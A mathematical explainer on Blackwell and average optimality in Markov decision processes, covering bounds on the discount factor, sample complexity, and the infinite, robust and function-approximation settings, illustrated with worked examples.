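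*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) states this characterisation for a class of robust problems, where the transition probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary MDPs are the special case with no uncertainty. The paper calls a policy with this property ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0. For average optimality, γ₀ can depend on ε and can approach one as ε shrinks, whereas Blackwell optimality requires a single γ₀ that works with ε = 0.

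The statement depends on using normalised value. A policy π's loss from state s is V*(s, γ) − V(π, s, γ). As γ approaches one, an average-optimal policy's loss need not vanish, but it stays bounded, so multiplying it by (1−γ) makes it vanish. Requiring the loss itself to fall below every ε gives bias optimality instead. The table shows how the loss behaves as γ approaches one, starting from the states where the policy falls short.

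| Policy | Loss in discounted value | Loss in normalised value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not average-optimal | grows without bound | tends to a positive number | Prize route: 1/(1−γ) − 1 − 3γ |
| Average-optimal, not bias-optimal | tends to a positive number | tends to 0 | Route through Wait: γ |
| Bias-optimal, not Blackwell-optimal | tends to 0 but stays positive | tends to 0 but stays positive | Late route to Coin: γ(1−γ) |
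| Blackwell-optimal | exactly 0 from some γ on | exactly 0 from some γ on | Straight to Home: 0 above γ = 2/3 |

A lemma by Turner and colleagues gives a way to calculate a suitable γ₀. They prove that the slope of every policy's normalised value, as a function of γ, has absolute value at most K‖R‖₁. Here ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and the constant K depends on the environment but not on the reward function. Each policy's normalised value is therefore within K‖R‖₁(1−γ) of its gain. The best normalised value is within the same distance of the best gain, so an average-optimal policy loses at most 2K‖R‖₁(1−γ) in normalised value. Any γ₀ with 1−γ₀ ≤ ε/(2K‖R‖₁) is therefore suitable.

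K can be large, and then an average-optimal policy can perform very badly at discount factors that look close to 1. The route through Wait loses γ(1−γ) in normalised value, which is below 0.01 once γ reaches about 0.99. If Wait is replaced by a chain of 1,000 states with reward 0, the route through the chain is still average-optimal, because it still ends in Home. But its normalised value is γ¹⁰⁰¹, which at γ = 0.99 is about 0.00004, compared with 0.99 for going straight Home. Its loss falls below 0.01 only when γ reaches about 0.99999. The slope of a policy's normalised value at γ = 1 is minus its bias, and this route's bias is −1,001, so K must be large in an environment with long detours.

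### When the sets coincide

The average-optimal set Π^avg(R) equals the Blackwell-optimal set Π*(R,1) exactly when, for each starting state, all average-optimal policies have the same discounted value at every γ. If the sets are equal, all average-optimal policies attain the highest discounted value once γ is close enough to one, so their values agree there. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so values that agree on an interval agree at every γ. Conversely, at least one Blackwell-optimal policy exists, and every such policy is average-optimal. If all average-optimal policies have the same value, they are therefore all Blackwell-optimal.

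The two sets coincide when only one policy is average-optimal. That policy must be Blackwell-optimal, since Π*(R,1) is not empty and lies inside the average-optimal set. The two-state exercise on IISc's slides is an example. The sets also coincide when every state has the same reward, because all policies then have the same value and both sets contain every policy. They coincide too when average-optimal policies differ only in their choice between actions with identical transition probabilities.

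The three-route environment shows how special these cases can be. Keep the transitions and let the rewards vary. If Empty has a higher reward than Home, only the Prize route is average-optimal, and the sets coincide. If Home has a higher reward than Empty, both Home routes are average-optimal, and the direct route leads the route through Wait by

γ[R(Home) − R(Wait)].

The two sets are then the same only if Home and Wait have the same reward. If the rewards differ, one of the two routes is better at every γ between 0 and 1, so there is only one Blackwell-optimal policy. The sets differ only in how the agent gets Home, and for almost all reward functions in a finite MDP, the policies in both sets lead to the same long-run outcome.

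### Two meanings of "γ = 1"

Discounted value is usually infinite at γ = 1, so we define an "optimal policy at γ = 1" by taking a limit as γ approaches one. The result depends on whether we take the limit before or after choosing the best policies. The limit of a policy's normalised value is its gain, and the policies with the highest gain form Π^avg(R). If we instead find the set of optimal policies at each γ below one and then take the limit of those sets, we get Π*(R,1).

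Turner and colleagues define Π*(R,1) as the limit of the discounted-optimal sets (Definition 4.1) and define Π^avg(R) separately (Definition 6.11). But just before the second definition, they write that when γ = 1, optimal policies "ignore transient reward" because average reward is the dominant consideration. This is true of the policies in Π^avg(R) but not of those in Π*(R,1).

Changing one transient reward can change Π*(R,1) without changing Π^avg(R). In the three-route example, if the reward in Wait rises from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, every policy keeps the same gain because the agent visits Wait at most once. Π^avg(R) therefore still contains both routes to Home. But the route through Wait now gives rewards of 0, 2, 1, 1 and so on, so its discounted return exceeds that of the direct route by γ. Π*(R,1) changes from containing only the direct route to containing only the route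 through Wait. Every policy in Π*(R,1) maximizes average reward, but transient rewards determine which of the policies that tie on average reward are included.

The ambiguity extends to the probabilities in the paper. The optimality probability at γ = 1 is the limit of its values as γ approaches 1, so it depends on Π*(R,1). The *average* optimality probability, which has its own notation, depends on Π^avg(R). If we are certain of the original rewards in the three-route example, the visit distribution through Wait has probability 0 of being optimal at γ = 1, even though the policy that produces it is average-optimal.

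## Choosing a discount factor close enough to one

Every reward function has some discount factor above which all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal, but no single factor below one works for all reward functions. Suppose Prize in the three-route example gives a reward of M instead of 3. From Start, the Prize route is then worth Mγ and the direct route γ/(1−γ), so the optimal choice switches from Prize to Home at γ = 1 − 1/M. For any fixed γ below one, a prize larger than 1/(1−γ) therefore makes the agent choose the Prize route, whose gain is 0, over Home, whose gain is 1. With M = 1,000, for example, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the Prize route, and only a factor above 0.999 makes it go Home.

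Capping the rewards doesn't help, because only their ratio matters here. If Prize gives a reward of 1 and Home gives 0.001, the optimal policy still switches at γ = 0.999. A safe choice of γ therefore depends on how finely the rewards can differ, as well as on the environment's transitions.

### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as

γ_bw = inf { γ : Π*(R,γ′) = Π*(R,1) for every γ′ between γ and 1 },

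where Π*(R,γ′) is the set of discounted-optimal policies at γ′ and inf is the greatest lower bound. Solving the discounted problem at any γ above γ_bw is then certain to give a Blackwell-optimal policy.

The classical definition of Blackwell optimality suggests a different threshold, γ(π), the smallest factor from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy π stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work often confused γ(π) with γ_bw, and that Dewanto and Gallagher use the symbol γ_bw for γ(π). The two thresholds differ in the example with returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first policy is optimal up to γ = 1/4, worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and optimal again from 1/2 onwards, so γ(π) = 1/2 for this policy. But the third policy ties with the first at γ = 3/4, so γ_bw = 3/4.

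For almost every γ above γ(π), any policy that is optimal at γ is also Blackwell-optimal. A policy that is not Blackwell-optimal can be optimal above γ(π) only by tying with π, which can happen at only finitely many values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik's conclusion that γ(π) is no use for computing a Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore a little too strong.

Even when γ is above γ(π), a solver may return a policy with a lower gain than π. Suppose one route gives rewards of 9, then −15, then 1 forever, and another gives 0 forever. The first has discounted value (4γ−3)²/(1−γ), which is positive at every γ except 3/4, where it is 0. The first route is therefore optimal at every discount factor, so γ(π) = 0. But the routes tie at γ = 3/4, so a solver may return the second, which has gain 0, instead of the first, which has gain 1.

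Grand-Clément and Petrik use the same argument that shows Blackwell-optimal policies exist to prove that γ_bw exists and is below one. Let γ̄ be the largest γ below one at which the discounted values of two policies are equal in some state, excluding pairs whose values in that state are equal for every γ. Between γ̄ and one, the order of the policies' values in each state does not change.

It follows that γ_bw ≤ γ̄, but the two can differ because γ̄ also depends on crossings between policies that are not optimal. With the original prize of 3, the values of the Prize route and the route through Wait cross at γ = 3/4. The direct route is better than both there, and the optimal choice no longer changes once γ exceeds 2/3.

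### An explicit bound

Finding γ̄ by comparing every pair of policies is impractical, so Grand-Clément and Petrik bound it using the size of the numbers that describe the MDP. They assume that all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m, and that no reward has a numerator larger than r∞ in absolute value. With S states, their bound is γ_bw < 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N], N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r∞ · m^(2S) · 4^S.

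The proof turns each crossing into a root of a polynomial p, since two policies have equal value at γ when p(γ) = 0. The degree of p is at most N, and multiplying p by m^(2S) gives integer coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most L. Rump (1979) proved that any two distinct roots of such a polynomial are more than η apart. Since p also has a root at γ = 1, every crossing below one is more than η away from one.

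For the three-route example, S = 5, m = 1 and r∞ = 3, so N = 9, L = 30,720 and η is about 10⁻⁴⁷. The bound therefore gives a discount factor that differs from one in the 47th decimal place, although any factor above 2/3 would work. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits and would round this factor to exactly 1.

The bound still matters for the theory of computation. Standard running-time guarantees for policy iteration grow with 1/(1−γ) and are useless at such a factor. The running time of linear programming depends instead on the number of digits needed to write γ, which grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP. Solving one discounted linear program with exact arithmetic therefore finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, with no assumption about recurrent classes or cycles. Grand-Clément and Petrik present this as the first such reduction for both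 Blackwell and average optimality. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) trace the root-separation method back to Andersson and Miltersen (2009), who used it to reduce average reward to discounted reward in two-player games, which include MDPs as the case where only one player makes choices.

### Tighter bounds

Two later papers lower the bound considerably. The first is *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* by Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025). Allamigeon and colleagues then improved on its bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is discounted-optimal if and only if no change of action in a single state improves it. It lowers the degree of the polynomials from about 2S to S − 1.

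They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. They then need to show that a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has no positive root too close to 0, which follows easily from a bound by Cauchy. Once any factors of ρ are divided out, the constant term is at least 1 in absolute value. If no coefficient exceeds C in absolute value and ρ is below 1/(2C), the other terms are too small to cancel the constant term, so every positive root is at least 1/(2C). For the Prize and direct routes, the polynomial is (M−1)ρ − 1, whose root, 1/(M−1), is twice Cauchy's bound.

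The resulting theorem assumes whole-number rewards no larger than W in absolute value and transition probabilities with a common denominator D. It implies

1/(1−γ_bw) ≤ 1 + 4 · W · D^(S−1) · K,

where K is the number of ways to choose half of S + 1 items, rounding down. In the three-route example K = 20, so the right side is 1 + 4 × 3 × 20 = 241.

| Bound applied to the three-route example | Largest possible 1/(1−γ_bw) |
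|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 8 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 322,560 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 241 |
| Exact value | 3 |

A discount factor of 0.996 is now provably enough for this example. The new bound also grows in proportion to the prize, as the exact threshold does. With M = 1,000, the bound is 80,001 and the exact threshold is 1,000.

Random transitions are a harder obstacle, because the factor D^(S−1) arises in actual cases, as Allamigeon and colleagues show with a chain of states. Consider their chain with six states and D = 10, with signs set so that the agent maximises reward. The agent can wait at the start for ever with reward 0, or accept a reward of −1 for an attempt to reach a state that gives reward 1 for ever. An attempt needs five successes in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Repeated attempts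 become worthwhile only when γ exceeds about 0.99999, and each extra state in the chain adds roughly another 9 to the end of that decimal.

This makes the bound of little use when the transition probabilities come from data. If we estimate them from 100 observations of each action in each of 50 states, D is 100 and D^(S−1) is 10⁹⁸.

Deterministic environments have D = 1 and avoid this factor, but their worst cases are less well understood. With W fixed, the largest possible logarithm of 1/ρ is between order (S log S)^(1/3) and order √S · log S. One method used to prove the upper bound comes from Gaubert and colleagues, but their version relied on a theorem about algebraic numbers that was missing a necessary condition. Allamigeon and colleagues give a corrected version.

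### The lower threshold for average optimality

If we need only an average-optimal policy, we can often use a much lower γ. The threshold is the smallest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is average-optimal. It never exceeds γ_bw, because Blackwell-optimal policies are average-optimal.

Suppose one route gives a reward of 2 and then 0, another gives 0 and then 3, and both give 1 at every later step. Both have gain 1, so both are average-optimal and the threshold for average optimality is 0. The second route's discounted value minus the first's is 3γ − 2, so the first route is better below γ = 2/3 and the second is better above it, which makes the Blackwell discount factor 2/3. If the second route gives 2.002 instead of 3, the Blackwell discount factor rises to about 0.999, while the threshold for average optimality stays at 0. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*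 (2021) uses a similar two-state example from Puterman's textbook, in which every policy has gain −1 but the policy with the better transient rewards is discounted-optimal only when γ exceeds 10/11.

In the M example the two thresholds are equal because the competing policies have gains 0 and 1. The last choice to stop changing as the discount factor approaches one therefore also determines the average reward.

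The threshold for average optimality depends on how far apart the policies' gains are. Each policy's normalised value lies within K‖R‖₁(1−γ) of its gain, where K is the environment's constant from the lemma by Turner and colleagues. A discounted-optimal policy's gain is therefore within 2K‖R‖₁(1−γ) of the best gain from every state. Let Δ be the smallest nonzero amount by which any policy's gain falls short of the best gain from any state. Once 2K‖R‖₁(1−γ) is below Δ, every discounted-optimal policy is average-optimal. Δ does not depend on differences in transient reward among policies with the best gain, however small those differences are.

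*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) gives a bound based on the same trade-off between a policy's shortfall in gain and the size of its bias, and proves with an example that the bound is tight. As Allamigeon and colleagues note, evaluating the bound requires knowing the average-optimal policies, so it is more useful for explaining the threshold than for choosing γ beforehand.

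In deterministic environments, a bound based on problem size is practical. Zwick and Paterson (1996) showed that 1/(1−γ) never needs to exceed 8WS³ for average optimality. With 50 states and rewards up to 10, the version of this bound by Allamigeon and colleagues gives about 830,000, while their general bound for Blackwell optimality gives about 10¹⁶. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since 1/(1−γ_bw) grows faster than any fixed power of S in some deterministic MDPs.

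When transitions are random, both thresholds can be extremely close to one. In the chain above, repeated attempts have gain 1 and waiting has gain 0, so an agent needs γ above about 0.99999 even to get an average-optimal policy.

### Settling for nearly the best average reward

The chain is hard because we required exactly the highest gain. If a gain within ε of the highest is enough, a much simpler rule applies to weakly communicating MDPs. In these MDPs, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so the highest gain g* is the same from every state.

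Let H be the span of a Blackwell-optimal policy's bias, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. The rule sets 1−γ = ε/H.

1. The best discounted value from any state is at least g*/(1−γ) − H. The Blackwell-optimal policy already achieves this, because its value differs from g*/(1−γ) by the bias at the starting state minus a weighted average of biases at later states.
2. Averaging a policy's normalised value over the states it visits in the long run gives exactly its gain, at any γ. This follows from averaging V(s) = R(s) + γ · (expected V at the next state) over the long run, since V has the same average at the next state as at the present one.

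A discounted-optimal policy therefore has a gain of at least g* − (1−γ)H, so under the rule it loses at most ε of gain. A policy whose discounted value is within δ of the best loses at most (1−γ)(H+δ). With δ = H, this loss is at most 2ε, so a rough solution of the discounted problem is good enough.

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.5 per step by staying in Field or 1 per step by staying in Orchard. A corridor of ten states with reward 0 connects them, and the agent can walk along it in either direction. Leaving Field becomes optimal when γ¹⁰ > 0.5, or γ above about 0.933. Here H is 10.5, so ε = 0.1 gives γ ≈ 0.990, which is well above this threshold.

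### How many samples the reduction needs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the choice of γ also affects how much data an algorithm needs. In the standard setup, the algorithm can call a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action, and the amount of data is the number of calls needed to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) gives an algorithm that draws the same number of samples for every state and action and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. It adds a tiny random amount to each reward so that standard solvers can find an exact optimum, then solves the estimated problem at γ = 1 − ε/(12H). With rewards between 0 and 1 and A actions, the total number of samples is of order SAH/ε²,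 up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general except in those factors.

Earlier reductions needed stronger assumptions or more samples. Jin and Sidford (2021) set 1−γ proportional to ε divided by a mixing time, which is how long the state distribution takes to become nearly independent of the starting state under the slowest policy. This time is infinite if any policy cycles. Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced it with H, which is always finite, but their method needed on the order of SAH/ε³ samples.

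*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) shows the source of the extra factor of 1/ε. The usual guarantee for finding a policy within δ of the best discounted value requires SA/[(1−γ)³δ²] samples. Setting δ = H and 1−γ = ε/H gives SAH/ε³. A guarantee of SAH/[(1−γ)²δ²] would give SAH/ε², which is 100 times fewer samples at ε = 0.01.

Zurek and Chen obtain the better guarantee by bounding the variance of the discounted return more tightly. The return can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the usual bound on its variance is 1/(1−γ)². But in a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal values of any two states differ by at most order H, since the agent can always get back to the good states. The variance under the optimal policy is therefore only of order H/(1−γ).

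If the MDP is not weakly communicating, H alone can be badly misleading. In another example by Zurek and Chen, one action gives 0.5 at every step for ever. The other gives 1 per step for T steps on average and then leads to a state that pays 0 for ever. The first action is optimal under discounting only when γ > T/(T+1), or about 0.999 for T = 1,000. Yet the optimal policy has the same bias everywhere, so H = 0, and choosing γ from H alone would allow any value. An algorithm would also need around T samples to see the transition to the zero-reward state.

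They therefore add a second quantity, B, the longest expected time that any policy spends in transient states. With 1−γ = ε/(B+H), a policy that is exactly optimal for the discounted problem has a gain within 3ε of the optimal gain from every state. The number of samples needed is of order SA(B+H)/ε², and again no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

Choosing γ in this way requires an upper bound on H, or on B+H, which may be impossible to get from data. Zurek and Chen prove that for any number of samples there are two four-state MDPs, one with H = 1 and the other with H arbitrarily large, that those samples cannot reliably distinguish. If the MDP is weakly communicating, one substitute is the diameter, which is the largest expected time to get from one state to another using the fastest policy for each pair. The diameter is at least H and can be estimated, but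 it is infinite if some state is transient under every policy.

A policy that meets the ε target need not belong to Π^avg(R). In the example with a prize of M = 1,000, dividing all rewards by 1,000 gives Prize a reward of 1 and Home a reward of 0.001. The Prize route has gain 0, which is within 0.001 of the best. With ε = 0.01, the rule for general MDPs gives γ ≈ 0.9967, at which the agent takes the Prize route. The guarantee holds, although the agent gives up all the available average reward. To rule this out, the permitted loss must be below the smallest gap in gain, Δ, which again requires knowing how small the differences in gain can be.

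### Signs of a poor choice and the cost of a high γ

If the optimal policy changes when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, then 0.99 is below γ_bw, unless the two policies have the same values at every γ. If the policy stays the same, 0.99 may still be below γ_bw. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build an MDP in which two policies alternate as the only optimal one, switching at any chosen list of discount factors. With six states, the switches can occur at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who tried only 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would see the same policy each time and might wrongly conclude that no higher discount factor would change it.

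Testing the policy that the solver returns is safer. To test for average optimality, we can compare the policy's gain from every state with the best gain from the linear program. To test for Blackwell optimality, we can use the one-state comparisons of Allamigeon and colleagues. For each change of action in a single state, we compute the difference in discounted value as a function of γ and check that the change brings no improvement at any factor between the chosen γ and one. This takes at most S(A−1) comparisons and does not require a worst-case bound on γ_bw.

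Setting γ very high to be safe makes the discounted problem slower to solve. Each round of value iteration is guaranteed only to shrink the error to γ times its previous value. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes up to 459 rounds at γ = 0.99 and up to about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy in normalised value also rises with 1/(1−γ) under the usual guarantee.

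Rounding also limits how close γ can be to one. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* points out that when γ is too close, a computer can no longer distinguish policies with equal gain, because their normalised values are almost the same. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, the route that pays 2 then 0 has a discounted value of about 100,000,000, and the route that pays 0 then 3 has one of about 100,000,001. Single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so a program that uses them treats the routes as tied and may return either one.

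## Checking the assumptions: infinite, robust and learned settings

As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the existence proof for Blackwell-optimal policies reduces the problem to a finite set of policies. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and transition probabilities that don't change with γ. It also requires that the agent can use any policy, because a restricted agent may have no policy that is best from every state.

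### A stopping problem with no best policy

Suppose an agent passes through states 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step n it can stop and receive 1 − 1/n at that step and for ever after, or go on and receive nothing. Starting from state 1, a policy that stops at step n has normalised value

γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n).

From n = 2 onwards, waiting one more step multiplies the discounted value of stopping by γn²/(n² − 1), which is above 1 exactly when n is below 1/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 10. The factor is exactly 1 at n = 10, so stopping at step 10 or 11 is optimal. At γ = 0.9999 the threshold is 100, and stopping at step 100 or 101 is optimal.

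In state n, continuing is optimal once γ exceeds 1 − 1/n². As γ approaches 1, the optimal policies therefore converge, state by state, to never stopping, which has gain 0. Yet the best normalised value rises from 0.822 at γ = 0.99 to 0.980 at γ = 0.9999, and tends to 1. No policy has gain 1, because stopping at step n gives 1 − 1/n, and choosing n at random gives an average of these values, which is also below 1. No average-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

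As in a finite MDP, each policy's normalised value tends to its gain as γ tends to one, and any two policies change order only finitely often. But the policies that stop at steps n and n + 1 change order at γ = 1 − 1/n², and these crossings accumulate at γ = 1, so there is no last crossing. The loss in normalised value from stopping at step n tends to 1/n. Therefore, for every ε > 0, some policy stays within ε of the best once γ is close enough to one, but no single policy does so for every ε.

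Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, cite examples with infinitely many states or actions in which no stationary policy comes within some fixed ε of the best average.

### Conditions that restore the link

The standard way to recover an average-optimal policy from discounted ones in infinite problems is the vanishing discount approach. Feinberg and colleagues use two conditions, stated here for rewards instead of costs. The first is a continuity condition on rewards, transitions and available actions, which always holds with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. The second is that, for each state s, the gap between V*(s, γ) and the least upper bound of V* over all states stays bounded as γ approaches one. Under both conditions, some stationary policy is average-optimal,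 and the best normalised value tends to the best average, which is the same from every state.

The stopping problem violates the second condition. In state 1 the gap is about 18 at γ = 0.99 and 198 at γ = 0.9999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a finite MDP also violates it if its best gain differs between states. One way to establish such a bound is to show that the effect of the starting state decays at a geometric rate, a condition that *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2020) discusses.

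These conditions do not guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy. Suppose stopping at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n once and 0 forever after. All discounted values now lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is bounded. Every policy has gain 0 and is therefore average-optimal. But the discounted value of stopping at n is again γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n), so the optimal stopping time still grows without limit as γ → 1, and no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

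### Upper and lower averages

To score a history-dependent policy that has no long-run average, we have to choose between the lower and upper limits of its running average. If its rewards alternate between runs of 0s and runs of 1s, with each run twice as long as the last, these limits are 1/3 and 2/3. The choice can decide whether a policy counts as average-optimal. Suppose the ratio of each run's length to the total length of all earlier runs grows without bound. The lower limit is then 0 and the upper limit is 1, so the policy scores the same as always taking reward 1 if we use the upper limit, but the same as always taking 0 if we use the lower.

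Discounting smooths out most of the swings. For the runs that double in length, the normalised value stays between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches one. If the agent can choose between these runs and a steady reward, the three criteria can rank the two options differently.

| Steady reward on offer | Better choice for γ close to one | Better lower average | Better upper average |
|---|---|---|---|
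| 0.4 | runs | steady | runs |
| 0.6 | steady | steady | runs |

In a finite MDP, some stationary policy attains the best average under either limit, so choosing the lower or upper average does not affect the best attainable score. With countably many states, a stationary policy can produce the runs by entering a new state at every step. If the alternative is a steady 0.6, the steady policy is Blackwell-optimal but does not have the highest upper average. If the alternative is a steady 0.4, the runs are Blackwell-optimal but do not have the highest lower average. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore may not be average-optimal. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gave a counterexample with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, gave fairly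 weak conditions that rule out such cases.

The order in which we take the expected value and the limit also matters. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows either the doubling runs or the same runs with 0 and 1 exchanged. Its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so its expected running average is always 1/2. But on either outcome the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3 and the expected upper limit is 2/3.

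### Robust problems

A robust MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. An adversary who knows the agent's policy picks the probabilities in this set that minimise the agent's return and keeps them fixed throughout. Grand-Clément and colleagues study two kinds of set, both closed and bounded. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but one choice can affect the probabilities for all the actions in that state, and the agent may then do better by randomising.

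Under average reward, the adversary may have no best choice. In an example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent has only one action and waits in a state with reward 0. The adversary chooses the probability α of leaving this state at each step. On leaving, the agent moves with probability 1 − α to a state that gives −1 for ever, and otherwise to one that gives 0 for ever. The gain is −(1 − α) for every positive α but 0 at α = 0, so the adversary can bring it arbitrarily close to −1 but can't reach −1. Under discounting, the adversary's best α is about 0.091 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.9999. As in the stopping problem, the discounted optimum tends to waiting for ever as γ tends to 1, and at that limit, α = 0, the adversary does no harm.

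The agent is better placed because it has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for every sa-rectangular problem, one of these policies is average-optimal, even compared with history-dependent policies. The result holds whether the average is defined with an upper or lower limit, and whether the expectation is taken before or after the limit. They also prove that every stationary deterministic policy that is discounted-optimal above some discount factor is average-optimal, but the proof gives no way to find that factor.

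Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist in sa-rectangular problems. In the counterexample, the agent has a second action in the waiting state, with its own set of possible probabilities. The boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often. As γ approaches one, the adversary's best choices move along these boundaries, and the better action switches at each crossing. Each action is discounted-optimal for some values of γ arbitrarily close to one, so both are average-optimal, but neither is discounted-optimal for all γ sufficiently close to one, as Blackwell optimality requires.

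ε-Blackwell optimality avoids this problem because it ignores differences in normalised value that vanish in the limit. In every sa-rectangular problem, some stationary deterministic policy is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0, and the finite equivalence between this property and average optimality still holds for such policies.

Ruling out infinitely many crossings is enough to guarantee a fully Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues do this by requiring the uncertainty set to be definable, which roughly means that polynomials and exponentials can describe it. Sets based on the usual norms, Kullback-Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance are all definable, so the counterexample is unlikely to matter in practice.

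| Transition probabilities | Average-optimal policy | Blackwell-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known | stationary and deterministic | stationary and deterministic |
| sa-rectangular set | stationary and deterministic | may not exist |
| sa-rectangular and definable set | stationary and deterministic | stationary and deterministic |
| s-rectangular set | may not exist, or may have to change over time and randomise | may not exist |

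The last row includes the Big Match, a game in which the adversary fixes a number p at the start and the agent can quit or play on at each step. Playing on gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Quitting gives 1 for ever with probability 1 − p, and 0 for ever otherwise. The adversary can hold any stationary policy to an average of 0, by choosing p = 0 if the policy never quits, and p = 1 if it has a positive probability of quitting at each step and so eventually quits. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at the first step, and either quits at once or plays on for ever, gets an expected average of 1/2 whatever p is. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can choose p = 1/2.

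High discount factors do not help in this game. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) show in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that a stationary policy that quits with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) at each step is discounted-optimal and guarantees a normalised value of 1/2. At γ = 0.99 this policy quits after about 100 steps on average, but its worst-case average reward is still 0, as it is for every γ below one.

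Grand-Clément and Vieille also ask how much memory the agent needs. They add an option for the adversary that gives 1/2 and keeps the game going even if the agent tries to quit, and they let the adversary mix its options with fixed probabilities. A policy that depends only on the step number can then no longer stay close to optimal, because the number of attempts to quit must at least approximately follow a geometric distribution, which independent choices at each step cannot produce. But one bit of memory is enough. The agent tosses a fair coin before each step, tries to quit on heads, and after the first tails never tries to quit again. In some other games, the agent also has to observe what the adversary does. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) explains that a history-dependent policy can learn the adversary's probabilities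 over time when they are fixed.

A simpler s-rectangular example by Grand-Clément and colleagues has no Blackwell-optimal policy because the best randomisation depends on γ. The agent chooses once between two actions, and for γ ≥ 1/2 it should take the first with probability 1 − 1/(2γ). This probability is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as γ → 1 without reaching it. Taking the first action with probability 1/2 loses (1−γ)/2 in normalised value, so this policy is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0.

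### Learned policies

Large problems have too many states to list an action for each one in a table. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, whose parameters many states share, so the agent can represent only some policies. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting then no longer identifies a best policy when the task never ends, because two representable policies may each be better than the other from some states.

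Suppose a process alternates between states X and Y, and the agent must take the same action in both because it cannot tell them apart. Action u gives a reward of 2 in X and 0 in Y, and action w gives 0 in X and 2 in Y. Starting from X, always taking u has discounted value 2/(1−γ²), and always taking w has discounted value 2γ/(1−γ²). Starting from Y, these values are swapped. Neither policy is best from both states at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so neither is Blackwell-optimal. Both have gain 1, however, so both are average-optimal among the representable policies. If w gives 3 in Y instead, its gain is 1.5, and it is better from both states once γ exceeds 2/3. Raising γ can therefore make one policy better from every state when the gains differ, but may not when they are equal.

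Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward. This gives each policy a single number only if its average reward does not depend on the starting state, which they assume. If X and Y instead led to separate permanent states, u could have the higher average reward from X and w the higher from Y, and average reward would not rank the policies either.

One reply is that discounting also gives a single number if we weight the starting states. The discounted objective is then

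J(π) = Σ μ(s) V(π, s, γ),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the objective in this way, as an expected discounted return over whole trajectories. If the process always starts in X, the first version of the example has a clear winner, u. Naik and colleagues answer that this gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life, since it may never see its starting states again. That is a reason to doubt the weights, but J still ranks every pair of policies, so the paper's title claims more than its argument supports.

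Normalised discounted values can be averaged over states, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. This average equals the gain, so the objective is average reward again and the discount factor affects only how an algorithm learns. But algorithms such as Q-learning, which choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in each state, do not always maximise this average.

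Naik and colleagues also write that a complete ranking guarantees a best representable policy. This is true if the agent can represent only finitely many policies, but a neural network with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many. In the stopping problem, gain ranks all the policies the agent might follow from state 1, but none is best.

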